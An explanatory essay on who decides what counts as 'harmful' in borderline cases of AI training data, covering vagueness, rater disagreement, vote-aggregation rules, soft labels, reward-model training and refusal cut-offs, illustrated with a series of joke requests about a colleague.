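# Who decides what counts as "harmful" in borderline cases of AI training data

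## What makes "harmful" vague, and where raters come in

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the preceding text. Developers build one in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns the patterns of a very large body of human writing, including abuse and bad advice. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it to answer usefully and decline certain requests, which requires examples that somebody has judged. Raters, whom many researchers call annotators, label, score or compare those examples. Increasingly, another language model, an AI rater, does the same work. Developers' questions to raters use everyday words such as "harmful", "unsafe" or "offensive", which have no precise boundaries.

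Suppose a chatbot receives ten requests for jokes about a colleague named Martin, each slightly crueller or for a slightly larger audience than the one before. Request 1 is for a line in his birthday card about how much coffee he drinks. Request 10 is for a joke mocking his recent breakdown, to be told in front of all his coworkers at the company's annual dinner. Almost anyone would say that helping with request 1 is harmless and helping with request 10 is harmful, but the same people would hesitate or disagree about requests 5 and 6.

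The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. For example, the extension of "dog" is the set of all dogs. Request 10 is in the extension of "harmful" and request 1 is not. Request 6 is a borderline case because "harmful" neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. A term is vague if it has one meaning and borderline cases.

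The condition about facts matters because it separates two kinds of borderline case. Some cases are borderline only relative to a method, and further inquiry would settle them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese just by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each step settles some doubts that the one before left open. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible inquiry could settle, and only this kind makes a word vague.

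One sharper word seems too small a change to make a harmless request harmful, but anyone who applies that reasoning nine times, starting from request 1, ends up calling request 10 harmless. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox and disagree about where the reasoning fails. Adding a third label, "unsure", would give raters two doubtful lines instead of one, because the middle of the series has no clear edges either. Request 4, for example, may be plain teasing or already borderline. A developer who needs a line can draw it after request 4 or after request 7. Both choices label the clear cases correctly, and philosophers call each one a precisification, a way of making "harmful" precise.

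Rating data show a similar pattern. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a collection of prompts that raters placed on a four-point scale of harm. For 225 of the prompts, the researchers compared the answers of 945 pairs of raters. Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale, with both raters choosing "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. When the researchers reduced the scale to two values, agreement measured by kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and 27.5% of the prompts got a different label on a second rating. These figures don't show how common borderline cases are in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. That made the sample rich in hard cases, and a prompt that misleads a classifier may not be borderline for people.

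### One request, four difficulties

Raters can disagree about a request for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Suppose a rater sees request 6 in this form: "Write a joke about Martin from accounts for tomorrow's team meeting. He got the figures wrong again."

The word "harmful" is ambiguous. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, list physical, emotional and reputational harm among its meanings. A rater who thinks of Martin's feelings may pass the joke, while a rater who thinks of his standing with his manager rejects it. These raters differ in interpretation because they attach different meanings to the word. If both have his feelings in mind and know the same facts, but one draws the line after request 5 and the other after request 7, they differ in threshold. The spreadsheet shows one "harmful" and one "safe" in both cases. Raters may also differ over whose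 harm counts. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of safety ratings for generated images, found that raters had varying ideas of how sensitive other people are to harm, and that safety tasks often leave raters to assume whose safety they are judging.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a speaker can clear up an ambiguous word by saying which of its meanings he intended, without departing from ordinary usage. He can't settle a vague word this way, because he can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A developer whose guideline (the written instructions for raters) limits "harmful" to emotional harm has picked one of the word's existing meanings. If the guideline also counts every request from number 6 upwards as harmful, the developer has made a new rule and has to defend it by its simplicity or usefulness, because the meaning of "harmful"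 gives no reason to prefer a cutoff at number 6 to one at number 7.

The rater also lacks relevant facts. Martin and the person asking may be old friends who trade such jokes every week, or the request may come from a manager who has been tormenting him for months. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that what counts as harmful varies across people and cultures, and also depends on who is using the assistant, when and where. A rater who sees one line of text has to guess at all this. Two raters who guess differently will label the request differently, even if they would agree on hearing the full story, so under the definition above such a case is under-described rather than borderline.

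Values can also conflict. The joke would please the person who asks for it but might hurt Martin. Askell and colleagues describe conflicts like this, where helping one person harms another, and others that involve only one person, such as when an honest answer hurts the feelings of whoever asked for it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often values conflict in training data. They took two datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers for safety or general quality, and had the language model GPT-4o judge each pair separately under each of 21 principles. A pair counted as a conflict if GPT-4o favoured one answer under at least one principle and the other answer under another. That happened in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, its judgments either favoured the same answer whenever they favoured one, or favoured neither answer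 under any principle.

The share depends on the choice of principles and on how GPT-4o reads them, and Buyl and colleagues concede that many principles are too vague for anyone to apply without discretion. They also found that even where the principles agreed, the human choice went against them in 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in the other, which is harder to attribute to conflict between principles. The raters may have been careless or applied a standard missing from the list, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the pair, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

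Even if the guideline defines harm as distress to Martin, the person asking has explained everything, and the developer has ruled that a colleague's distress outweighs a laugh, the rater must still decide whether the embarrassment that request 6 would cause amounts to distress. That doubt is vagueness in the strict sense, and in practice it nearly always occurs alongside the other three difficulties. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a similar division for developers' general principles, such as "avoid harm": principles may conflict, may be too broad to settle a case, or may meet unclear facts, and each time somebody has to add a judgement that the principle does not supply. Breadth alone does not make a term vague, since "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

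Researchers who study disagreement among raters seldom treat vagueness as a separate category. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) divide disagreement into mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguity in the written policy, and real differences in values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports an earlier list by Sandri and colleagues (2023), which consists of sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, with subjectivity the main source for offensive language. A threshold difference over request 6 could be classed as "ambiguity", "subjectivity" or "values". The classification matters because Oesterling and colleagues propose better training for mistakes, a clearer policy for ambiguity, and deliberation for differing values. They acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and values is often blurred, since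 whoever clarifies a policy has to choose whose understanding of it prevails. Clarifying a vague policy likewise requires choosing among different ways to make it precise.

A split vote is weak evidence that a case is borderline. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their context, raters gave exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected errors and counted raters as agreeing when they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different readings of the comment, and even then the raters usually recognised the other reading as valid.

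### Where raters' judgements enter training

Developers collect human judgements at several points in fine-tuning, but raters see the word "harmful" or a near synonym at only some of them.

In the simplest case, a rater reads a request, or a request together with the model's answer, and labels it safe or unsafe. Two popular public datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, consist of such labels, and neither comes with a detailed guideline. The rater decides directly what counts as harmful, but it is not always clear whether the label applies to the request or the answer. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets contain both but allow only one label. If the chatbot declines request 10, "unsafe" is correct for the request and wrong for the answer, and a rater who confuses the two will make an error that looks like a moral disagreement.

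Safety classifiers, or guard models, depend on the same kind of label. They are separate programs that screen what goes into a chatbot or what comes out, sorting text into permitted and forbidden. The dataset in *Paved with True Intents* is meant for these classifiers. It adds to each request a short description of what the person seems to want, typically about eleven words. One entry has the intent "Get ways to insult someone" and the label "Completely Harmful". Such a description makes the guess about missing facts visible, but it is still a guess.

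People also write example answers for the chatbot to imitate. Without being asked whether request 6 is harmful, a writer treats it as acceptable if she writes the joke and as unacceptable if she writes a friendly refusal. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists example answers among several forms of human input, along with rewrites of a model's answer and written comments on it. In all of these, the line between harmful and acceptable is implicit unless the instructions name harm as something to avoid.

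Comparisons are the best-known form of input, and supply the human part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps. Raters rank two or more answers to the same request. If several people have ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. Finally, the chatbot goes through further training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. As Buyl and colleagues explain, developers usually assume a simple relation between scores and choices:

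P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so no score marks where harm begins. But if raters prefer the joke to a refusal at request 5 and the refusal to the joke at request 6, training pushes the chatbot to joke at 5 and decline at 6. This creates a boundary in its behavior, although nobody called either request harmful.

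Whether raters are asked about harm directly depends on how the comparison is worded. Often they are asked only which answer is better, with few instructions. Askell and colleagues typically asked raters for the more helpful and honest answer, without mentioning harm. One dataset that Buyl and colleagues examined has separate judgements for "more helpful" and "safer", so its raters do have to apply a vague term, though in comparative form. The comparative form is easier in one respect, because a rater can be sure that one joke is crueller than another without knowing whether either is harmful.

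When an AI rater compares answers, people supply the principles or examples it applies. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model compares answers using one principle at a time. The principle determines whether the comparison is about harm. The narrower principle "Respect privacy" leaves less to discretion than "choose the less harmful answer", but a joke about Martin's breakdown that names no diagnosis could still be a borderline breach of privacy. The written principle does not determine the label in such a case, so the label also depends on the AI rater's earlier training.

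### Three jobs for a rater

A rater who marks request 6 "harmful" may be doing one of three different things. Coyne distinguishes them by the reason the rater's answer gives the developer.

| Role | What the rater's "harmful" means |
|---|---|
| Proxy | "The developer would call this harmful." |
| Evidence | "As far as I can tell, this is harmful", or "people in this community would find it harmful." |
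| Authority | "This is to count as harmful", from someone with a right to decide. |

Coyne calls the proxy role "extension", because the raters extend the developer's judgement to new cases. The roles differ most clearly when developer and rater disagree. A developer who uses raters as proxies can overrule them freely, since the aim was to reproduce the developer's view. If raters are sources of evidence, their answers give the developer a reason to reconsider, as a witness's testimony would. If raters have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their answer even without being convinced by it. Coyne does not think a lone rater has this authority. In his account, the raters must be a random or representative selection from the population, and the developer must probably also have agreed to let the group decide.

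All three roles occur in practice. Coyne finds the first in OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, whose developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Anthropic's paper on RLHF from the same year comes closer to treating raters' judgments as evidence, as it let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne's example of authority is "jury learning", in which a classifier's developer states openly which groups of people decide its output, and in what proportions.

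Coyne argues that raters cannot be both proxies for the developer and an authority in their own right, because what suits them to one role undermines the other. To get good proxies, a developer selects raters who share its opinions, trains them on worked examples and corrects them when they stray. Each of these measures reduces the raters' independence from the developer, which a representative group needs to have authority. To the objection that raters work for the developer and so can never be independent, Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do with independent agencies. This shows that a rater panel could have authority, though few rater panels have the legal protection that an agency has. His argument also applies only when a single judgement serves both roles at once. A developer could still decide the clear cases itself, say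 requests 1 to 3 and 8 to 10, and give the middle of the series to a representative panel whose verdict it promises to accept.

Evidence and authority fit together more easily. People can have reason to accept an answer both because it is probably correct and because of who gave it, since the first reason concerns the answer's content and the second concerns the procedure. Coyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But the two can still conflict. If a member of a representative panel privately thinks request 6 is harmless but knows that most of the people she represents would be appalled by it, she has to choose whether to put her own judgment or theirs first.

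Serving as a proxy for the developer is usually also different from providing evidence, because the developer's opinion and the facts are different things. But if the developer wants the model to follow the facts, or the community's view, then a good proxy is a good source of evidence.

Instructions rarely specify which standard raters should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that such an instruction could refer to company policy, the rater's own sense of the words or community standards. He suggests that this ambiguity partly explains the low agreement many projects report, which is plausible, but he offers no experiment to test it. The ambiguity matters mainly in borderline cases, where the label can depend on which reading the rater adopts, because in clear cases all three readings give the same label.

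Disagreement about who should settle the borderline cases comes largely from three questions. The first is whether a case such as request 6 has a right answer that a rater could get wrong. The second is how much rater pools, the groups from which developers recruit, differ in where they draw the line. The third is how anyone could test a rater's competence, and justify the test, when competent people disagree.

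## How labels on borderline cases become a model's boundary

A rating of request 6 goes through several steps before it affects what a chatbot does. The developer recruits raters, gives each request to a few of them and turns their answers into a label. It may then drop the requests on which the raters disagreed most. It trains a model on the rest, and somebody decides how high a request's harm score must be before the model refuses it. Each of these steps can change which requests the chatbot refuses, even if all the raters understand "harmful" in the same way and know the same facts.

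### Two pools and ten requests

Suppose that each rater has a personal threshold on the scale from 1 to 10 and calls every request above it harmful. A rater with a threshold of 4.8 rejects requests 5 to 10, and one with a threshold of 6.3 rejects only 7 to 10. In each pool the thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Pool A's mean threshold is 5.5 and pool B's is 4.5, so B is slightly stricter. The share of a pool that calls request n harmful is then

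share(n) = Φ((n − m) / 1.5)

where m is the pool's mean threshold and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the middle of the series, the formula gives these shares:

| Request | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pool B | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The most common way to turn ratings into a label is a majority vote:

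label = 1 if (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_K) / K > 1/2, otherwise 0

Here K is the number of raters who judged the request, and yᵢ is 1 if rater i answered "harmful" and 0 if rater i answered "safe". If everyone in pool A voted, requests 6 to 10 would be labeled "harmful"; a vote of everyone in pool B would add request 5. The pools agree on the other nine requests, but the label on request 5 depends on which pool the developer hired.

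These figures are invented, and real raters are less consistent. But real groups do differ in where they draw the line, and they may also use a rating scale differently. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) proposes a way to calibrate severity ratings across demographic groups, because combining uncalibrated ratings can cause harm downstream. The paper is about scales with several grades, but a yes-or-no label has a simpler form of the same problem, since each rater decides privately how severe content must be to count as harmful.

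### Sampling and counting

Developers ask only a few raters from a pool. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) describes three to five ratings per item as the convention, with the most common answer becoming the label. If three raters drawn from pool A judge request 5, each has a probability p = 0.37 of answering "harmful". The probability that at least two of them do so, giving the request the label that pool B's majority prefers, is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 31%.

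A cautious developer might use a one-flag rule, which counts a request as harmful if any rater flags it. The probability that request 5 is labeled "harmful" is then 1 − (1 − p)³, or 75%. If the developer instead requires all three raters to flag it, the probability falls to p³, or 5%. With three raters from pool A, the first request more likely than not to be labeled "harmful" is number 5 under the one-flag rule, number 6 under majority vote and number 7 under unanimity.

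Adding raters has opposite effects under different rules. For request 5 and pool A, the probability of a "harmful" label changes as follows:

| Raters per request | Majority vote | One flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 31% | 75% |
| 11 | 18% | 99% |
| 101 | under 1% | almost 100% |

Under majority vote, a larger sample of raters brings the label closer to the verdict of the whole pool, while under the one-flag rule each additional rater is another chance of a flag. A developer who uses the one-flag rule and hires more raters to make the labels more reliable therefore also makes them stricter. *GRASP* (2023) applied a version of this rule to chatbot conversations that raters had judged on 16 kinds of safety problem, counting a conversation as unsafe if any one of those judgements was "unsafe". This combines answers to different questions rather than answers from different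 people, but adding questions can also only make the overall label stricter.

The labels also depend on whether the same people judge all the requests. If one trio labels the whole series, its majority line falls at the median of the three raters' thresholds. For trios from pool A, that median has a standard deviation of about 1.0, which equals the distance between the two pools' means, so the chance selection of raters can move the line as far as a change of pool does. If a different trio judges each request, the labels can also contradict each other. About one time in ten, request 5 would be labelled "harmful" and the crueller request 6 "safe", although no individual rater holds that view.

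Contradictions of this sort may be one reason for a finding in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, a 2024 study from the AI company Cohere. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared ways of aggregating safety labels from demographically diverse raters. They found that the labels contradicted one another and that existing aggregation methods did not remove the contradictions. These methods also erased differences between groups defined by several traits at once, such as age and ethnicity. In a more recent analysis of 350 chatbot conversations, each judged by 123 people, Oesterling and colleagues trained a separate model of each rater's labels and used these models to identify views that a majority vote would suppress.

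The appropriate rule depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that if they are proxies for the developer, a single winning answer often makes sense, because the developer has one view and disagreement is mostly noise. If they supply evidence about an objective fact, a majority vote may be defensible on an argument that goes back to Condorcet. A larger majority is more reliable when raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If they supply evidence about community standards, the developer should keep the percentage, because it shows how divided the community is. If they have authority, the rule should be chosen for its fairness, and majority rule is the usual starting point. In the example, 101 raters make it almost certain what pool A's majority thinks of request 5. Condorcet's argument makes the majority's view evidence of the request's safety only if there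 is a fact about its safety and each rater is more likely than not to get it right.

### How many raters an item needs

For requests near the boundary, even the pool's own majority is hard to establish. A developer would need about 53 raters for request 5 to distinguish 37% from an even split with the usual 95% confidence, but only a few for request 1.

Pandita and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied how best to divide a fixed number of ratings among items to find out which of two models better matches people's answers. More raters per item means fewer items. They fitted a simulator to five sets of real ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and chatbot conversations. For each simulated item, it produced simulated answers from people, from a model that matched the human pattern and from a slightly worse model. They then looked for the smallest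 number of ratings at which a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

The best number of raters per item depended on how the model was scored. When the score was the model's agreement with the most common human answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. For total variation, which adds up the gaps between the share of people and the share of model outputs giving each possible answer, the best number ranged from 40 to 240, though the total never exceeded 1,000 ratings. Korn and Welty (2026), two members of the team, concluded in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

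Some of these designs are strange if taken literally. For the toxic comments, the best design under total variation used 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment, so it covered only about eight comments. Eight may be enough to tell two simulated models apart when the worse one has errors added on every item. But a real model might do well on insults and badly on medical advice, and eight comments could easily miss the difference. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the simulation by collecting new ratings.

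The simulation treated every rating as independent, although in practice the same person usually rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, drops that assumption. Showing a difference in accuracy between the models took 500 ratings of toxic comments when the researchers ignored who had rated what, but 2,500 when they kept each batch of comments together with the people who had rated it. This fits the example of the single trio, because a strict rater is strict throughout the batch, so her twentieth rating adds less information about the pool than a new rater's first.

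The number of ratings needed per item may differ between testing and training. For testing, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. But they also cite work by Lin and colleagues (2014), according to which training benefits more from single ratings of many items than from several ratings of fewer items. This is plausible because a model trained on many similar items does some of the averaging itself.

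### Dropping the contested requests

A developer can also remove requests on which raters disagree, reasoning that a nearly even vote makes a poor training label. Suppose it keeps only requests on which at least 90% of pool A agreed. It then keeps requests 1 to 3 as "safe" and 8 to 10 as "harmful", and removes requests 4 to 7.

The finished model will still have to respond to requests like these. The first request it refuses could be any from number 4 to number 8, and all five of these lines fit the remaining labels perfectly. The line the model adopts depends on how it generalises from the clear cases. No rater has decided how it should do this, and the developer may never have examined it. If the model learns a simple scale of cruelty and treats both sides alike, its boundary will fall halfway between requests 3 and 8, at 5.5. The same filter applied to pool B keeps requests 1, 2 and 7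 to 10, which puts the halfway point at 4.5. The pools can therefore still produce different lines after filtering, even though the remaining labels contain no conflicts.

The model may also learn something other than cruelty. If requests 8 to 10 all mention Martin's health and requests 1 to 3 don't, refusing every joke about health fits the labels just as well. Such a model would refuse to write a get-well card for a colleague who wants to be teased about his appendix, and might accept a vicious joke about his divorce. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, identifies a similar error in guard models, the boundary false positive, in which the classifier flags a safe request because it resembles a harmful one in topic or wording. Examples include a question about chemical safety and a clinical discussion of eating disorders. Removing the sensitive vocabulary from the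 safe examples can't solve the problem, because safe and harmful requests share it. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore adds harmless examples from close to the boundary, which are the kind that filtering by disagreement tends to remove. However, missing borderline examples are only one possible cause of such errors, and somebody still has to judge that the added examples are harmless.

With few raters, filtering doesn't reliably remove borderline cases. Three raters from pool A agree on request 5 about 30% of the time by chance. When they agree, their answer is "safe" in 83% of cases, although only 63% of the pool would give that answer. So a dataset that keeps only unanimous items can contain many borderline requests that look clear, and their labels favor the majority answer more than the pool does.

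### What training does with the labels

A classifier learns by reducing a penalty for wrong predictions. The usual penalty is cross-entropy:

L(q) = −p · log(q) − (1 − p) · log(1 − q)

The model's output q is a number between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. For an ordinary label, p is 1 if the label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "safe". For a soft label, p is the share of raters who answered "harmful". The slope of the penalty L is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the penalty is lowest when the model outputs exactly p. For request 5, where p = 0.37, the penalty is 0.66 at q = 0.37, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 1.71 at q = 0.01, where the model is almost certain that the request is safe.

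An ordinary label pushes the output for its item towards 0 or 1. But the training data contains many requests that resemble request 5, and if the model can't tell them apart, the output with the lowest average penalty is the proportion of them labelled "harmful". If a single rater from pool A labels each request, this proportion is about 0.37, the same as the soft label for the whole pool. If three raters vote on each request, it is 0.31, and if 101 raters vote, it is close to 0. Single ratings spread over many items can therefore preserve information about disagreement, most of which is lost when a large panel votes on each item.

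Training on comparisons similarly uses the logistic formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, to fit the gap between two answers' scores to the share of raters who prefer each. Suppose raters who find a request harmful prefer the refusal and all others prefer the joke. For pool A, the best fit at request 5 scores the refusal log(0.63/0.37), or 0.53 points, below the joke. At request 6, it scores the refusal above the joke by the same amount.

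If the chatbot were trained only for high scores, it would always joke at request 5 and always refuse at request 6, turning a 63% majority among raters into 100% of responses. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the earlier model was equally likely to joke or refuse, the ideal refusal rate is then σ(d/β), where σ is the same logistic function, d is the refusal's lead in points and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the chatbot refuses request 5 37% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred refusal. With β = 0.1, it refuses about 0.5% of the time. The value of β, a technical setting unrelated to harm, therefore determines whether the chatbot reproduces the split among raters or almost always gives the majority's answer.

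Comparisons can also fail to produce any ranking. Three raters might compare three answers to request 6: a sharp joke, a mild joke and a refusal. One rater ranks them in that order. Another prefers the mild joke, then the refusal, then the sharp joke. The third wants a refusal but thinks a sharp joke is better than a mild one. Two of the three prefer the sharp joke to the mild one, two prefer the mild joke to the refusal, and two prefer the refusal to the sharp joke. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal for all three answers, so the votes don't push the chatbot toward any of them, and it responds according to its earlier habits.

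### A test on hate speech

Soft labels keep more information, but they don't necessarily make a model better at borderline cases. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, using HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three raters labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. The boundary posts are the 405 of these (42.6%) that some raters labelled "hate speech" and the others "offensive".

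The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model much smaller than those in current chatbots. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels, in which a two-to-one vote became 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output, or head, for each of 106 raters and averaged the heads' predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
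| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary posts | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotation is at fault and that later changes to training can't fix it. They recommend a graded scale of harm, human review of posts the model classifies with low confidence, and raters from the communities the posts target.

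The accuracy figures support this conclusion less well than they appear to, because accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, which is unreliable near a boundary. If three raters from pool A split over request 5, the chance that two of them said "harmful" is 37%. A model that perfectly captured the pool's views would answer "safe" every time and match the majority in only 63% of these splits. HateXplain has three labels, so its maximum accuracy is different, but even a good model would be expected to have low accuracy on disputed posts. Most of the errors on disputed posts also matched the label an outvoted rater had given. The drop in confidence is better evidence of a benefit, since a system could use it to pass doubtful posts to a person. But part of the drop comes from averaging 106 differing predictions, which lowers confidence almost automatically. The researchers point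 out that averaging also merges the views that the separate heads had kept apart.

The same study has rare evidence on why raters disagree. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of raters, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had. Among pairs who chose different labels for a boundary post, this overlap was above one half in 58.2% of cases, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was similar for raters who disagreed (0.586) and raters who agreed (0.568), and the difference was not significant. Careless reading is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. Different thresholds would explain it well, but so would different interpretations of the labels. For example, two raters can highlight the same slur while one takes "hate speech" to mean an attack on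 a group and the other takes it to mean extreme hostility towards anyone. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three raters per post are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

These results come from one dataset and small classifiers. There is less research on how the same choices affect chatbots. According to *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), no earlier work had examined how raters' demographic diversity interacts with technical choices in fine-tuning.

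### Choosing the score at which to refuse

A classifier that outputs 0.37 for request 5 has not yet decided anything. Somebody has to choose a cut-off c, and the system refuses when q is greater than c. If the model has learned each pool's shares exactly, the first request it refuses is:

| Cut-off | Trained on pool A | Trained on pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 6 |

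With a cut-off of 0.3, the model trained on pool A has the line that pool B's majority would have drawn. A developer could therefore get the stricter line from the more lenient pool, or get the more lenient line from the stricter pool by setting the cut-off at 0.7. The choice of pool, the number of raters, the counting rule and the cut-off can each change which requests the system treats as harmful. Soft labels postpone the choice of a line until someone sets the cut-off. With majority labels from a large panel, the cut-off matters much less, because the model's output is close to 0 at request 5 and close to 1 at request 6, so almost any cut-off gives the same result.

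Using only a few raters can defeat the purpose of waiting to apply a cut-off. With three raters, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If the model reproduces the labels item by item, a cut-off of 0.3 means that a single "harmful" rating is enough for a refusal, just as under the one-flag rule. The model comes closer to the share of the whole rater pool that would call a request harmful only if it averages over many similar requests.

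People often justify a cut-off by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. If q is the probability that a request is harmful, refusing above 0.3 is the best policy when wrongly helping is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as wrongly refusing. This works for an uncertain fact, such as whether the person asking is Martin's friend or his tormentor. After training on soft labels, though, q estimates the share of raters who would say "harmful". If 37% of raters call request 5 harmful, that doesn't mean there is a 37% chance that it is harmful, and if the case has no right answer, there is no such chance to estimate. The cut-off would then need another justification, for instance that a request should not go ahead if more than 30% of people object.

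Some recent guard models let the operator decide how to treat borderline cases. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with a third label, "controversial", for content whose classification may reasonably vary with context or policy. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. Strict mode matched Aegis, a public benchmark, better because Aegis's own policy is strict. The model's reported average across benchmarks uses the better mode for each one, so an operator would need to know in advance which mode fits each benchmark's policy to match that score.

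*OpenGuardrails* (2025) criticises this arrangement because an operator must accept or reject all the controversial items together. Its own system lets an operator set the sensitivity to any value from 0 to 1 for each request, without retraining the model. A company could use the same model and ratings to block requests 5 and 6 in an app for schools and allow them in a tool for comedy writers.

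## The view that the developer's own policy should decide

A developer that recruits the raters, counts their votes and sets the cut-off already strongly influences which requests its chatbot refuses. One view is that it should use this influence openly, by deciding where "harmful" begins, writing the decision down and having raters apply it on its behalf.

One argument for this view concerns responsibility. If the chatbot writes the joke in request 6 and the joke humiliates Martin at the team meeting, he can complain to the company that sells the chatbot, but not to a contractor who once marked a similar request "safe". Coyne argues that the proxy role leaves responsibility entirely with the developer. If raters are witnesses or have authority, the developer has some grounds for not interfering with their answers, so it bears less of the responsibility. Coyne also gives some weight to the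 developer's interests, especially on questions of style and helpfulness, because what a chatbot writes affects the company's reputation and may even count as the company's speech.

A written rule is also easier to apply consistently and to criticise. Suppose the guideline counts a joke about a colleague's mistake as harmful if the person asking plans to tell it in front of the colleague's manager. Two raters who know the manager will be at the meeting should give request 6 the same label, whatever they think of such jokes. Someone who finds the rule too strict for teams that enjoy teasing each other can point to the sentence they object to, which they couldn't do if the label came from two contractors outvoting a third.

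Finally, when raters each follow their own view, they can produce a line that nobody chose, as with the contradictory labels on requests 5 and 6 in the earlier example of changing trios. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that most language datasets have this kind of defect. They say the labels have no clear use because the datasets' creators neither recorded the range of opinion properly nor made raters apply one standard.

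These arguments are stronger against careless delegation than against delegation in general. A developer could announce that it will follow the majority of 101 raters from a named population. That rule would also be fairly consistent, and the developer would still be answerable for choosing it. Coyne himself recommends the proxy role only for some questions. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard settles the matter, he thinks either the developer or a representative group may decide. For offensiveness, he would consult community standards. He also warns that the proxy role risks elitism, because it gives a few designers power over decisions that affect many other people.

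### How two companies instructed raters in 2022

InstructGPT is the best-known example of raters as proxies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In its own account of the project, OpenAI says the researchers also gave raters feedback on specific examples and talked to them informally.

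The researchers' opinions also influenced who got the job. Coyne reports that candidates flagged sensitive content in a small set of examples, and OpenAI usually turned down those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers also compared candidates' rankings of answers with their own, and scored the replies candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. Candidates then assessed their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups. Coyne points out that this self-assessment fits the proxy role poorly, because it selects for knowledge that the researchers may lack.

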